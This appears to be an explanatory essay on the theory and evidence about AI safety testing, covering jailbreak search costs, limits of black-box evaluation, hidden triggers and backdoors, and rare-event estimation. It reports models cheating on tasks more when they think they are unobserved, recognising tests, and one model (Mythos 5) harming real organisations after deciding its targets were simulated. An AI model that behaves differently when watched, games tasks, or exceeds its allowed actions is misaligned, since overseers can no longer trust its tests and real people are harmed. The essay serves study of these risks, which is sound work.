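| 1 in a billion | 25 | 5 | 2 |
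| 1 in a trillion | 32 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 in 10^100 | 234 | 47 | 12 |

Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds 6.9/β sentences to the bound, however rare it already is. When β is 5, that is less than a sentence and a half. Drawing a thousand answers and showing the user only the best-behaved one adds exactly as much. An instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, raises the bound in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count in favour of the good component, so the guarantee requires more text from the attacker than it would with a single prompt. None of these measures makes the bound infinite, because that requires α to be exactly zero.

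Still, a short prompt may be impossible to find. The toy model's 128-bit secret fits into 22 letters and digits. Wolf and colleagues avoid this problem by building prompts from text sampled from the bad component, and they prove that most samples work if they are long enough. With the values they measured in one case, six sentences would succeed at least 90 per cent of the time. But this makes the search easy only for someone who has the bad component, which they acknowledge nobody can extract from a real model. In their experiments they used a substitute, a copy of the model trained to behave badly, which required access to the weights. The theorem does not show how good a substitute has to be.

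The experiments used Llama 2, an open model family from 2023, and tested behaviours such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration. The bad component's estimated weight was between about one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion, and the estimated β was between 5 and 20. For agreeableness, the fitted values predicted that about three sentences would make the chat model misbehave, which was close to the number needed in practice. An instruction to behave well delayed the misbehaviour by about one sentence.

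The same kind of measurement on the model before its safety training gave a β only a fifth as large. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring out with a prompt. In the table, when the probability of bad behaviour falls from one in a million to one in a trillion and β rises from 1 to 5, the prompt needed shortens from 18 sentences to seven.

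### Whether real models are such mixtures

Any distribution over texts can be written as a mixture, for example by sorting the training data by source. But the theorem also requires that one component behave badly after every possible prompt, keep a fixed weight over texts of every length, and never start to resemble the other component (though one version allows the difference to fade slowly).

A model that chose each sentence independently of the preceding text would not meet these conditions. Suppose that, whatever it has read, it produces a rude sentence 1 per cent of the time and a polite one otherwise. Rudeness has a positive probability, yet no prompt can raise it above 1 per cent. The model isn't a mixture in the required sense because a writer who was rude most of the time would produce long texts that this model almost never produces. The model's probability of producing a hundred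 rude sentences in a row is 10^−200, so no fixed weight for the rude writer fits texts of every length. The paper's abstract states that, for any behaviour with a finite probability, some prompt can trigger it, but people who quote this tend to omit the qualification "within the limits of the framework".

Unlike the coin-tosser, real language models adapt to what they read, which is why they are useful. Wolf and colleagues also found that well-behaved and badly behaved text formed separate clusters in the internal representations of the Llama models. This makes it plausible that bad text in the prompt raises the chance of more bad text.

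The support for the exact formula is weaker. In one experiment, the Llama 2 chat model represented the good component, and its difference from the badly behaved copy stayed above a positive minimum as the prompt got longer, as a good component's should. In another, the same chat model represented the whole mixture, and the difference shrank towards zero, as a mixture's should. But one model can't do both on the same prompts, so the measured β must depend on details of the set-up as well as on the model.

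The theorem is also about a model with fixed weights and without filters. Companies usually add filters, which raise separate questions about computation.

### Positive probability without the mixture

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, drop the mixture but keep the idea that training makes bad answers rarer without making them impossible. They call training support-preserving if every answer that had a positive probability before training still has one afterwards. They add a filter that can query the model at most *q* times per prompt before choosing an answer. Their proposition is that for each *q*, a single positive lower bound on the rate of harmful answers holds for all such filters.

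The premise is too easy to satisfy, because the formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero. Unless the developer cuts off the least likely words, every string of words has a positive probability in every model, including one that nobody would call dangerous. The size of the residual rate matters, and the proposition does not give it. Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's answers to some prompt are harmful, and that a filter with perfect judgement draws 64 independent answers and releases a harmless one if it can. It fails only if all 64 are harmful, which has a probability of 10^−128. If the filter could return a fixed refusal instead, it would never have to release a harmful answer.

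The measured rates were far higher. With the filter that did best overall, the smallest model listed (3 billion parameters) gave answers scored as harmful 42 per cent of the time with one query, 28 per cent with 16 and 26 per cent with 64. The largest (120 billion parameters) did so 24, 12 and 9 per cent of the time.

The figures were still falling at 64 queries, although Dutt and colleagues interpret the levelling-off as a floor. Rates this high can't be explained just by harmful answers having some positive probability. They more likely reflect inaccurate filters and the choice of prompts. The scoring may also contribute, because it relied on features such as keywords and step-by-step instructions and could count a harmless tutorial as harmful. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge the scoring's limits and write that they do not claim that alignment is impossible.

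### Search cost in hours and dollars

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole range of such requests. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also reports that, for requests about biological misuse, its experts needed 10 minutes to find one in a leading system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, in another released six months later.

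The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The comparison involves only two systems and one of the most heavily defended kinds of request, so it does not establish a general trend. UK AISI found that some very recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available attacks, and that progress was much more limited outside biology and for models whose weights anyone can download. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's results, the speaker attributes the gains to targeted investment by companies. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness.

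The two times also measure different tasks, which accounts for some of the 40-fold difference. In the 10-minute case, the expert found and applied a published weakness, while in the seven-hour case the testers had to develop a new attack.

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for malicious hacking requests to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

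For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automatically generated prompts against four models. It estimated how much an attacker using the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

| Tester and model | Kind of request | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
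|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, first unnamed system | Biological | 10 minutes |
| UK AISI, second unnamed system | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| UK AISI, GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| FAR.AI, Grok 4.5 | All domains tested | $58 |
| FAR.AI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | All domains tested | Under $300 |
| FAR.AI, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | All domains tested | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |

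The last row gives a lower limit for one set of tools. FAR.AI withheld some attacks and assumed a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

It is hard to tell from the hours UK AISI's testers spend how long an outsider would need, because the testers are experts and may have privileged access. In September 2025, for instance, OpenAI said it had given them prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the one that took seven hours.

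### Why the cost keeps changing

Once a failing input is public, nobody has to repeat the search for it. If a jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and a thousand people use it, the search costs $14 per user. Anyone who read about the seven-hour attack could carry it out in minutes, at least until the company blocked it.

Blocking a jailbreak works only where the company still runs the model. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reported that the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a single jailbreak for hacking requests, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June after Anthropic had dealt with it. If people have already downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't repair their copies, so a published jailbreak keeps working. People with the weights can also cheaply remove the model's tendency to refuse, without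 looking for a jailbreak.

Automation is also changing how hard failing inputs are to find. Seven hours of an expert's time is a real obstacle, partly because there are few such experts. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. Once a program does the searching, the cost depends on the price of computation and of access to the target model, and the attacker can run many searches at once.

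Developers can automate the search too. OpenAI used intensive automated testing to find universal jailbreaks and improve GPT-5.6's safeguards. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average with Astra and between two and three with Sol. The increase is modest by itself, but refusal is only one layer of the defence, and each extra attempt gives the company another chance to notice the account.

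How hard a jailbreak is to find also doesn't show how much it helps the attacker. An answer that breaks the rules may be wrong, or a beginner may be unable to use it. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a benchmark that measures a jailbreak's outcomes and impact rather than simply whether one exists.

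Many attackers don't need a particular model. If Grok 4.5 is good enough for an attacker's purpose, searching for a failing input costs $58, however well Anthropic and OpenAI defend their own models. Strong safeguards help most while only the best-defended models can do the dangerous task. UK AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare. In late 2025, it estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

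## What testing can and cannot rule out

Users may eventually give a model an input that no tester could have produced. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who posed the ELK problem, gave the example of a model that behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, in which case it does something terrible. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge, and nobody had found its factors when Christiano wrote. Testers can't produce the failing input, but a better algorithm or a large quantum computer might eventually find the factors, which would then appear in news reports, textbooks and users' questions.

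### Why adversarial training fails here

Adversarial training of a language model means searching for inputs that make it misbehave and then training it to behave well on them. With the RSA-2048 model, the search never finds one, so the training leaves the model unchanged and no misbehavior is recorded.

White-box access doesn't make the search easier. A tester who understood the model completely could check a proposed pair of primes with one multiplication, but she would still have to find the pair. She would know that a failing input exists, because mathematicians can prove that a number has factors without finding them, and she would presumably reject the model immediately. A reader of the toy model with the hashed secret could not be sure that a failing input exists. Adversarial training would not show the tester that one exists, and nobody can yet read a large network well enough to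 rely on spotting the condition that causes the failure.

One proposal is to let the tester alter the model's internals as well as its input. If some part of the network computes whether the primes are present, she can set that part's output to "true" and observe how the model behaves. This may raise false alarms, since a harmless model that can predict how a malicious rival would act also has the means to form malicious plans. It may also miss a real danger, because a network could compute the condition in such a scrambled way that no small change switches it on.

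A low probability of failure in testing also doesn't show that failures will be rare in use, because users may choose different inputs from testers. If a model fails only when given the two prime factors of RSA-2048, and testers submit random pairs of 1,024-bit numbers, each pair has about a 6 × 10^−617 chance of triggering the failure. But if somebody factored RSA-2048, thousands of people might paste the primes into a chatbot the next day, and the model would fail for all of them.

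In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton (2025) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a less exotic trigger, the date. He imagines a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032 yet, and behaves well as long as it is not. Testers can change the dates on some newspaper articles to simulate 2032, but an intelligent model may detect inconsistencies between the articles that real newspapers from 2032 would not have.

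### How wrong a clean test record can be

Theorems can quantify this problem. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a model with a set of trigger inputs, which make up a share ε of the inputs in testing and a larger share δ in use. The model is indistinguishable from a safe one on all other inputs. Each output has a loss between 0 and 1, and *L* is the difference between the average loss on triggers and the average loss on other inputs. The tester runs *m* random tests and estimates the model's average loss in use.

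1. Compare a safe model with an unsafe twin that differs from it only on triggers.
2. In use, the average losses of the two models differ by at least δ*L*.
3. The chance that all *m* tests miss the triggers is at least (1 − ε)^*m*.
4. If they all miss, the tester sees the same results from both models, so she has to give both the same estimate.
5. One number cannot be close to two values that are δ*L* apart. Averaged over the two models, her error is at least δ*L*/2.

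Her expected error on at least one of the models is therefore at least (δ*L*/2)(1 − ε)^*m*. Srivastava's less direct proof gives half this bound, (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*.

Suppose triggers make up one input in a million during testing and one in ten during use. The table gives Srivastava's bound for *L* = 1.

| Number of tests | Chance that every test misses | Lower bound on the worst expected error |
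|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.025 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.023 |
| 1 million | 37% | 0.009 |
| 3 million | 5% | 0.001 |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 0.000001 |

A hundred thousand tests reduce the bound by less than a tenth. Three million would probably expose the trigger, as the 3/*m* rule predicts. But the tester doesn't know ε, so can't tell how many tests are enough. If the trigger is the factors of RSA-2048, none of the test counts in the table would noticeably reduce the bound.

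The problem arises when ε and δ differ. If the tests are a random sample of real use, the two shares are equal, and Srivastava's bound after 100,000 tests cannot exceed about 0.000001, whatever the share is. A trigger common enough to matter would then appear in the tests. In Srivastava's everyday examples of a gap, a self-driving car tested in hardly any snow may have an owner who drives in snow every day, and a chatbot tested on polite prompts may have users who are rarely polite.

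### Testers who choose their questions

This theorem assumes a passive tester, who takes whatever inputs are drawn from the test distribution. An adaptive tester chooses each input based on earlier results. For example, she can test the car in snow and, if it brakes a little late, test it in more snow.

To prove a bound that also covers a tester who chooses each input based on past answers, Srivastava uses a random hash function to spread the triggers over the whole input space. Every input then has the same chance ε of being a trigger, and past answers give no clue about where the next one is. Choosing inputs cleverly is therefore no more likely to find a trigger than choosing them at random. The worst expected error is now at least (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε).

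With the same figures as before, that is about 0.0000002*L*, roughly 100,000 times smaller than the passive bound. It is so much smaller because scattering the triggers also hides them from users. If every input is equally likely to be a trigger, ordinary users will hit one about as rarely as the tester does, so the unsafe model is only slightly worse than the safe one.

Triggers can therefore be rare for an adaptive tester and common in use only if the inputs in use depend on information she lacks. Srivastava constructs an example using a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Each input is a pair of strings, and it is a trigger if applying the function to the second string gives the first. Random pairs almost never match. Someone who holds the secret can work backwards from any first string to a matching second one, so every input in use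 can be a trigger. The tester must also be unable to compute the function forwards, or she could create a trigger by picking any second string and calculating the first.

Srivastava attributes the large gap to computational hardness, but a black-box tester can face the same gap without it. In the toy model with one secret string, if the builder gives the string to the users but not to the tester, she can only guess, and showing that she will fail requires no theorem about hard problems. Hardness matters more when the tester can look inside the model. Her search of the RSA-2048 model fails even then.

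Privileged information can come from the passage of time as well as from a saboteur. For example, nobody testing a model today has the newspapers of 2032. But a tester can think to test for snow, so the self-driving car example supports the passive theorem and not the stronger one.

### Looking inside

Srivastava also proves a positive result about white-box testing. If a probe can read from the model's internals whether an input is a trigger, with a known error rate, the tester can correct for the errors and estimate the loss in use. The number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy then depends on the quality of the probe, and no longer on how rare triggers were in testing.

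But the samples have to include inputs from actual use. If the probe correctly classifies 90 per cent of triggers and 90 per cent of other inputs, the theorem requires about 1.5 million of them to get within 0.01 of the true loss with 95 per cent confidence. A tester who has real inputs and can score the model's outputs would do better to average the scores without using the probe, since fewer than 20,000 scored outputs give the same guarantee. The probe is more useful when outputs are hard to score, or to warn of harm before it is visible. Measuring its error rate also requires some known triggers, which the tester did not have.

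If a tester uses a stand-in for real inputs, the error grows with the difference between the two. Srivastava gives a formula for this error, but it requires an upper bound on that difference, which nobody can measure before release.

Srivastava says the theorems concern models built to be as bad as possible and don't imply that typical trained models hide behaviour in this way. This caveat is less reassuring because trained models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use.

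### Models that recognise tests

Models can often recognise when they are being tested, and they have become better at it as they have become more capable. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls Claude Mythos 5.2 a particularly good example. Oversight is becoming harder in other ways too. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

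Srivastava's theorem requires a model to have an internal signal that differs between testing and use, and to behave worse when that signal indicates it is not being tested. A model that recognises tests has this kind of signal, but it may behave just as well when it thinks it is not being tested. It may also suspect a test just as often when it is talking to real users, in which case the signal would hardly distinguish the two situations.

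Even a model that usually recognises tests is easier to catch than one with a one-in-a-million trigger. Suppose a model suspected a test in 95 per cent of test cases and misbehaved only in the other 5 per cent. Testers who ran a hundred independent cases would have a more than 99 per cent chance of catching it, provided that they recognised the misbehaviour. In practice, testers can't be sure how often a model suspects a test, because it may do so without mentioning it.

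It helps to distinguish, as cheema does, between evaluation awareness, which is recognising a test, and evaluation invariance, which is behaving the same way whether or not it is a test. Using interpretability tools, Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema points out that the company said little about how this awareness changed the choices, or by how much. The effect would be harmless if the model only took more care over formatting.

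*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured the effect directly. On a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it.

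Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than other models across a set of tasks designed as traps. It did cheat on a coding task that had exploitable flaws by accident. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the 34 and 7 per cent figures come from a single environment. Still, the result is close to what Srivastava's theorem describes. A test openly presented as a test would have understated this model's cheating about fivefold, and a tester relying on experience with Fable 5.1 would not have expected that.

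A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when UK AISI researchers recreated the situation, the model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

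Fable 5.2 behaved better when told its behaviour was being measured, while Mythos 5 seems to have treated being in a test as permission to misbehave. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. That belief is a weak excuse, because a model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation can do real damage.

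Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In an earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at UK AISI tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed sabotage. This is good evidence that the models don't sabotage research whenever they get the chance, but much weaker evidence that they wouldn't do so when confident that nobody is testing them. After the July incident, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test.

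Srivastava's worst case is no longer purely hypothetical, but nobody has shown it in a deployed model. Testers could look for it by varying how realistic a test looks and seeing how much the model's behaviour changes. This works only if the model sometimes fails to tell a test from real use. Otherwise, testers would need a method that doesn't depend on producing a convincing input.

### Estimating risk without finding a failing input

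ARC has been looking for such a method. Suppose a detector can tell whether a model's proposed action would be catastrophic. ARC wants to estimate the probability that a random input from a chosen distribution sets off the detector, even when that probability is far too small for any such input to turn up in testing.

The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which an action counts as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once. Researchers studying the network might find the feature responsible for each respect and learn that each feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs. If the features are independent, all 20 are active together with a probability of (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is too low for any search to find such an input. This estimate depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. If one hidden condition switches on all 20 features, the true probability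 could be as high as 1 per cent.

Testers don't know who will be president in 2032, but they can fill in the name on a forged newspaper at random, along with every other detail they are unsure of. Almost all the resulting newspapers will look fake, though a few may happen to look right. A good estimator would not need a convincing one. As Hilton describes it, the estimator might identify three neurons that each check one detail, determine that the model would misbehave if all three fired together, and output a small positive probability of misbehavior without a single observed case.

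It might even work with inputs that people can describe but cannot produce. Hilton suggests the distribution of all inputs whose hash begins with a long run of zeros. For Christiano's model, the equivalent would be texts that contain the factors of RSA-2048.

A rough estimate can still be useful. The Alignment Research Center argues that a harmless model is extremely unlikely to carry out a complicated catastrophic plan by accident, whereas a deceptive model waiting for an opportunity will occasionally mistake a test for a real one. If it does so once in a trillion times, testers will never catch it, but the estimate only has to be accurate enough to show that its rate of catastrophic behavior is far higher than a harmless model's. The developer could then train the model to lower the estimate. This approach requires a reliable catastrophe detector, which nobody yet knows how to build.

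### Results on small language models

The first experiments estimated the probability of a much simpler kind of event, in which a language model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is one particular token. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed random strings, such as jumbled English words or fragments of computer code, to models with one, two and four layers. They ran each model about four billion times to find how likely each token was, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was allowed the equivalent of only 65,536 runs.

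Two of the methods used importance sampling, altering the distribution of inputs. Angell and colleagues later used importance sampling for harmful answers, but altered the model instead. The other two methods fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolated from it, without looking for a string that works.

The better of these two, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the numbers in the model's last layer into two uncorrelated parts. Suppose the model picks the word "tree" only if both parts are unusually high, and that each is unusually high in one run out of 10,000. In 65,536 runs, each part will be high about six or seven times, but probably never both at once. The method pairs the first part from every run with the second part from every other run, which gives more than four billion combinations. About 43 of them will have both parts high, so the estimated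 probability of "tree" is one in 100 million. This is correct if the parts are independent, but being uncorrelated doesn't guarantee independence.

Both versions of importance sampling performed best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition and then ordinary sampling. The second extrapolation method, which fits a bell curve, was hardly better than guessing the same number for every token. Wu and Hilton also improved the raw estimates by adjusting them with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens, an adjustment that would not be available in practice.

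ARC is still more interested in extrapolation, partly because it can handle cases that importance sampling cannot. For example, if a model computes a 256-bit hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling fails. But treating the hash as random gives an estimate of 2^−256 for the probability of that output. Extrapolation also offers a new way to train. Using importance sampling to reduce a risk means finding bad inputs and training on them, which is a form of adversarial training and has the same weakness.

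The experiments differ greatly from the problem that motivates them. The words in the input were independent of one another, and the "catastrophe" was a single token, which a developer could block. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that the behaviour people worry about is more likely to involve long outputs or a series of actions in the world.

A later study, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), suggests that no one method is best for every purpose. On the same task, it tested a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A probability of one in a billion, for example, is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. The method moves through the model's internal states, getting closer to the rare event at each step. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat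 quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that someone checking for catastrophes might well prefer. The new method depends on how well a fitted distribution matches the model's real internal states, and that match is likely to matter most in the rare cases.

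### Back to random networks

In 2025, ARC turned to simpler systems. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the new goal as outperforming random sampling at understanding what networks do. The idea behind it is the matching sampling principle, which is roughly the conjecture that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, some method of reasoning from the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

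The researchers first studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic kind of neural network, with random weights and therefore no learned structure to discover. In October 2025, Hilton reported a method that beat sampling on networks with one layer and expected to have one for several layers soon. By May 2026 the group had published the multilayer method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Sampling a network a million times reveals almost nothing about events rarer than one in a million. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with a similar amount of computation, the new method sometimes estimated the probability of events a hundred times rarer to within 30 per cent. The researchers also trained a network using such estimates instead of samples, which worked, but no better than ordinary training.

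These are real advances, but on networks with no practical use. The researchers don't yet know whether they can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones when they need high precision. The executive director who rejoined the group in 2026 calls its programme "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

Trained networks are harder still, because an estimator can't treat them as random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* suggests that an estimator for a trained network will probably need a record of the training, and that one for a network chosen by an adversary will need information about how the adversary chose it. Hilton's version of the principle similarly lets the estimator receive advice that points out hidden structure. His standard example is a backdoor. There may be no efficient way to tell whether a network contains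 one, and the person who planted it is best placed to give that advice.

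## Theorems that rest on unproved hardness assumptions

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only on inputs carrying a secret trigger. The theorem that no efficient test can reveal whether a network contains one assumes that certain problems from cryptography have no fast solution. A similar theorem concerns the filters that companies put around language models. The assumptions are reasonable, because experts have looked for fast solutions for decades without finding any. But in October 2026 AI models refuted one of the best-known hardness assumptions in computer science, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it matters which assumption a theorem uses.

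### How a reduction transfers hardness

Computer scientists can rarely prove outright that a problem needs a lot of computation. Lance Fortnow explained in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity blog, 2016) that the field lacks the tools for this and relies on hardness assumptions instead. Researchers assume that one problem is hard, then use a reduction, a way of turning one problem into another, to show that a second problem must be hard too.

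In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. A short reduction shows that a fast method would also solve 3-SAT. Take again the formula

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅)

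1. Invent one person for each part of each clause, nine people in all.
2. Make two people friends if they come from different clauses and don't contradict each other. The first clause's "x₄" and the third clause's "not x₄", for example, are not friends.
3. Look for three people who are all friends.

Any such group has one person from each clause, and setting the variables as those three people require satisfies the formula. For example, x₁, x₃ and x₅ form such a group, so setting all three to true satisfies it. Conversely, any assignment that satisfies the formula makes at least one part of each clause true, and the people for one true part from each clause are all friends. A fast way of finding groups of friends would therefore give a fast way of solving 3-SAT, so if 3-SAT has no fast solution, neither does finding these groups.

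A reduction from one problem to another shows only that the second is about as hard as the first, or harder. Turning a timetabling problem into a 3-SAT formula therefore shows that timetabling is not much harder than 3-SAT, but timetabling may be far easier. The size of the translation also matters. This reduction needs only three people per clause, but one that needed 2^*m* people for *m* clauses would show nothing useful.

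Worst-case hardness was enough for the results about verifying networks, but it is not enough for cryptography, because a cipher is useless if only a few unusual keys are hard to break. Cryptographers therefore assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate. A proof that a task is impossible "under standard cryptographic assumptions" shows that anyone who could do it quickly could also do something that cryptographers have long tried and failed to do. The task may still be possible with unlimited time.

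### Detecting the trigger instead of the backdoor

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under such assumptions, a supplier can plant a backdoor in a model that no efficient examination of the model will reveal. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study the problem of detecting whether a particular incoming input triggers a backdoor. This problem is easier because the user supplies the trigger, so the defender doesn't have to search for it.

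They define success by a game between an attacker and a defender.

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an original function from some class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. Each function answers 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give the opposite answer on the trigger, but may differ from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
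4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability one half. She has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description, and the attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

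The random trigger is essential. Suppose each function in the class marks exactly one input. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose an original that marks the trigger and a backdoored version that marks some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that marks one random input, along with an unrelated input, so she could do no better than chance.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension, and otherwise cannot. The VC dimension, a measure of the class's flexibility, is the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Agarwal's models, which output 1 above some threshold and 0 otherwise, form a class with VC dimension 1, because none of them outputs 1 for a smaller input and 0 for a larger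 one.

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the function she received.
2. Learn a new rule from these examples, and use it to predict the answer on the suspicious input.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh examples and take a majority vote.
4. Raise the alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's own answer.

Each sample must be large enough to learn from but small enough that it will probably miss the inputs the attacker changed. The proof shows that, with enough votes, the defender is wrong with probability at most about 15ε times the VC dimension. The table applies this bound to a class with VC dimension 1,000.

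| Largest share of inputs changed | Examples in each sample | Guaranteed chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 200,000 | 98.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 85% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | −50% (vacuous) |

Rare triggers are the easiest to recognise when they appear in an input, even though they are the hardest to find in testing. In the toy model with one secret string, for example, a rule learned from random examples predicts ordinary behaviour on that string, so the model's different answer reveals the trigger.

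### Defending in a reasonable time

The method as stated takes exponential time because of its learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues show that any fast learning algorithm can replace that one. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled examples of any function in the class to produce, with high probability, a rule that is nearly always right. Every such class is efficiently defendable if ε is small enough.

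Some classes of functions, such as decision trees, are easier to defend against backdoors than to learn. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an answer, so a random input follows any given path of *k* checks with probability 2^−*k*. To change very few answers, the attacker needs the trigger to follow a long path in either the original tree or the backdoored one. A random trigger rarely follows a long path in the original, so the long path is almost always in the backdoored tree, and the defender can detect the trigger by counting checks. For trees with at most 1,000 end points, and backdoors that change the answer on at most one input in 2^60, the defender can reject any input that takes 30 or more checks and be wrong less than once in a million. This method runs the tree only once and involves no learning, but it assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

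Polynomial-size circuits cannot be efficiently defended against backdoors if one-way functions exist and indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. These circuits are networks of logic gates that can carry out any fast computation, including a neural network's. An obfuscator rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. Under the standard definition, which the blog post *Obfuscation* (2026) explains, nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs with the same behaviour. An attacker with such an obfuscator can make a clean circuit and a backdoored one that no fast defender can tell apart noticeably better than by guessing at random, even if she is given the trigger.

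A defender with unlimited time could easily catch the same backdoor. A class of circuits that each take a million bits to describe has a VC dimension of at most a million, so if the backdoor changes the circuit's output on one of 2^128 inputs, this slow defence fails with probability below 10^−31. The defender lacks time rather than information, much as robust classifiers can exist without any fast way of finding them.

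Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient defence is possible for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input size. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, though a trained network may be obfuscated in the looser sense that people cannot read it.

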